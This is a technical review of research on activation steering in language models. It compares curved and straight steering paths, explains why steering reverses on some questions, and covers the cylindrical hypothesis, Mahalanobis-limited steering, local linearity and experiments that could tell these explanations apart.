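When the values of a concept lie along a curve, steering in a straight line moves activations out of the region they naturally occupy. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B's activations on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a loop for days and months, and has two ends for letters and ages.

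To compare the paths, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between a start and an end, such as Tuesday and Friday. The probability moved through the days in order along the curve but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day.

The table shows how far the answer probabilities strayed from the model's natural ones, added up along each path.

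| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42.

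If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two adjacent days would be 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre, where the activation has little information about the day. A straight push is therefore a fair approximation for a short step but not for a long one. A covariance matrix cannot reveal this problem. The average activation is at the centre of the circle, so a Σ⁻¹ penalty measured from the average is lowest there, even though no natural activation lies nearby.

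Following the curve can also prevent side effects. In another task, the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words from its prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface left the other coordinate nearly unchanged, but straight paths again made the probability jump.

In all these comparisons, both paths end at the same activation, so curvature affects only the points in between. The language tasks used simple concepts with a known structure and measured only the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy, which may not lie on a simple curve.

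### Texts that respond the wrong way

Braun tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of test questions. The share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%.

Two geometric measurements predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. The first is the average cosine between the mean difference and the difference for each contrasting pair. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, which implies an average cosine of roughly 0.5. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because the differences pointed in conflicting directions and largely cancelled. This implies an average cosine below 0.25. The second is the gap between the two class averages along the steering direction, divided by the typical standard deviation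 within a class. Steering worked better when this ratio was large.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun computed vectors from seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 for the same behaviour, yet the formats tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This fits Braun's view that no single direction approximates some behaviours well.

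Disagreement among the pairs is compatible with the linear theory. With a fixed readout vector r, adding αv changes the score by α rᵀv on every text, however much the pairs disagree. Answers that move the wrong way are harder to explain with the theory, because they imply that rᵀv has the wrong sign for those questions.

Even in a fully linear model, a confound could make steering have opposite effects on different questions. The intended answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. Suppose the vector raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 0.5 but also raises the log-odds of A by 1. The log-odds of the intended answer then rise by 1.5 when it is A and fall by 0.5 when it is B. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the variation between questions to such answer labels, and considers this one case of a more general disagreement among directions.

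Braun also found that when a behaviour's classes overlapped along the mean difference, a linear discriminant completely separated them. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists. Braun fitted the discriminant to the same 1,000 activations it separated, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

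In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why steering affects texts differently, while still assuming that concepts are directions. For each text, they take the activation for the prompt with an added instruction to express the concept and subtract the activation for the original prompt. This difference is the axis of an imaginary cylinder. A steering vector computed from other texts has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it.

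According to the hypothesis, the perpendicular part mixes many concepts, and it helps the target concept appear if the target dominates the mixture but delays it if other concepts dominate. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures can produce the same difference vector, so an engineer cannot tell from that vector which case applies.

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts in two models by gradually removing the perpendicular part of the steering vector. As they removed more of it, the concept took stronger steering to appear, but the text also stayed coherent under stronger steering. In a second test, texts with similar difference vectors were no more likely to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034).

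An ordinary linear model can explain both results. In the first, removing the perpendicular part also shortens the push. If the steering vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the axis, removing all of the perpendicular part cuts the squared length by 75%, so the text should stay coherent at higher strengths. The concept should also need a higher strength to appear if its readout vector overlaps with what was removed. In the second, texts can need different strengths because they start with different scores. If the concept appears at a score of 3 and each unit of strength adds 1, a text that starts at 0 needs a strength of 3 and one that starts at 2 needs a strength of 1, even if their difference vectors are parallel. Comparing pushes of equal length on texts with equal starting scores would be a stronger test of the hypothesis.

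### Limiting the push by Mahalanobis distance

If damage comes from leaving the range of natural activations, a limit on distance should reduce it. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance of activations that show the target behaviour. This is the Σ⁻¹ cost, measured from the target average instead of from the original activation. At each token, the method chooses the largest α that keeps h + αv within the distance that contains 95% of the target examples. The squared distance is quadratic in α, so the largest permitted α is a root of a quadratic equation. If no α satisfies the limit, the method uses the one that comes closest.

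In the toy reviews, every positive example has a squared distance of 2 from the positive average. With 2 as the limit, the method moves the negative review at (0, 0) to (6, 3) using α = 1.5 and the negative review at (2, 2) to (6, 4) using α = 1. It does not move the positive review at (6, 4).

The table gives averages over six models and three open-ended tasks. A steering score of 1 means steering corrected every answer that lacked the target behaviour, and a negative score means it spoiled answers that already had it. MERA sets the steering strength from a linear probe's score.

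| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Mean difference, α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |

The results support adjusting the strength to each activation, but they do not establish that Σ⁻¹ is the right penalty. Vogels and colleagues did not compare their limit with an equally strict limit on ordinary distance. Their method also differs from the others because it steers only at layers where the mean difference classifies examples well. It computes distances from principal components that contain only 40% of the variance, so it ignores many of the low-variance directions in which Σ⁻¹ penalises movement most. In Gemma-2-2B, keeping 30–42% of the variance gave the best steering scores, and loosening the distance limit improved them slightly, but those comparisons did not measure coherence.

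### The case for local linearity

None of these results rules out a linear theory of weak pushes, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) provides direct evidence for such a theory. The paper computes each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the layer's output changes with its input, at activations from different texts. Jacobians from the same layer were strongly correlated, so one matrix per layer may be a good approximation for many texts. Part of this similarity may arise because each layer adds what it computes to its input, which puts an identity matrix in every Jacobian.

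Skifstad and colleagues then used these matrices to plan a push at every layer, balancing the error in the target score against the size of the pushes. Their method steered toxicity, truthfulness and refusal better than earlier methods, and they derived a bound on the error in the target score. But the method adjusts each push to the actual activation at that layer, which corrects errors in the linear approximation, so its success does not show that an uncorrected linear forecast would be accurate.

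*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also supports a roughly linear readout. It measured how well a model's output layer could decode a concept directly from an earlier activation. Steering with mean differences worked best where the output layer decoded the concept well, and had no effect where the concept was present but the output layer could not decode it.

Some apparent failures of linearity may come from bad probes. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, refitting the readout vectors greatly improved linear predictions of side effects. Other failures may come from steering too strongly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering collapsed near the end of a 2-billion-parameter model, where the same settings produced pushes about 2.5 times as long as they had two layers earlier. If damage grows with the square of a push's length, these pushes would do about six times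 as much damage. But the activations at that layer were also 2.5 times as long, so the pushes were no larger relative to them, and strength may not fully explain the collapse.

### Telling the explanations apart

Experiments with weak pushes could distinguish between most of these explanations. They would require the gradient of a behaviour's log-odds with respect to the activation, which is the exact readout vector for very small pushes on a given text.

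- **Excessive strength.** Reversals and jumps should disappear as α falls, and pushes of α and −α should have equal and opposite effects on each text.
- **Bad probes.** The gradient averaged over many texts should forecast the effects of weak pushes well, even where a probe does not.
- **Readouts that vary between texts.** Each text's own gradient should forecast its response to a weak push, but the average gradient should not.
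- **Confounded examples.** Recomputing the vector from balanced examples should remove most of the reversals. In Braun's experiments, the reversals should also depend on whether the intended answer was A or B.
- **Separate regions with boundaries.** Weak pushes should do almost nothing, and the effect should jump at a strength that depends on how far the text is from a boundary.
- **Curvature.** Straight pushes should work for short steps and get worse with distance, and curved paths should help most where the activations curve most. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports this last pattern in two small models, as measured by linear classifiers applied to the steered activations. In one of the models, it reports the same pattern for the probability of answers that match the target behaviour.
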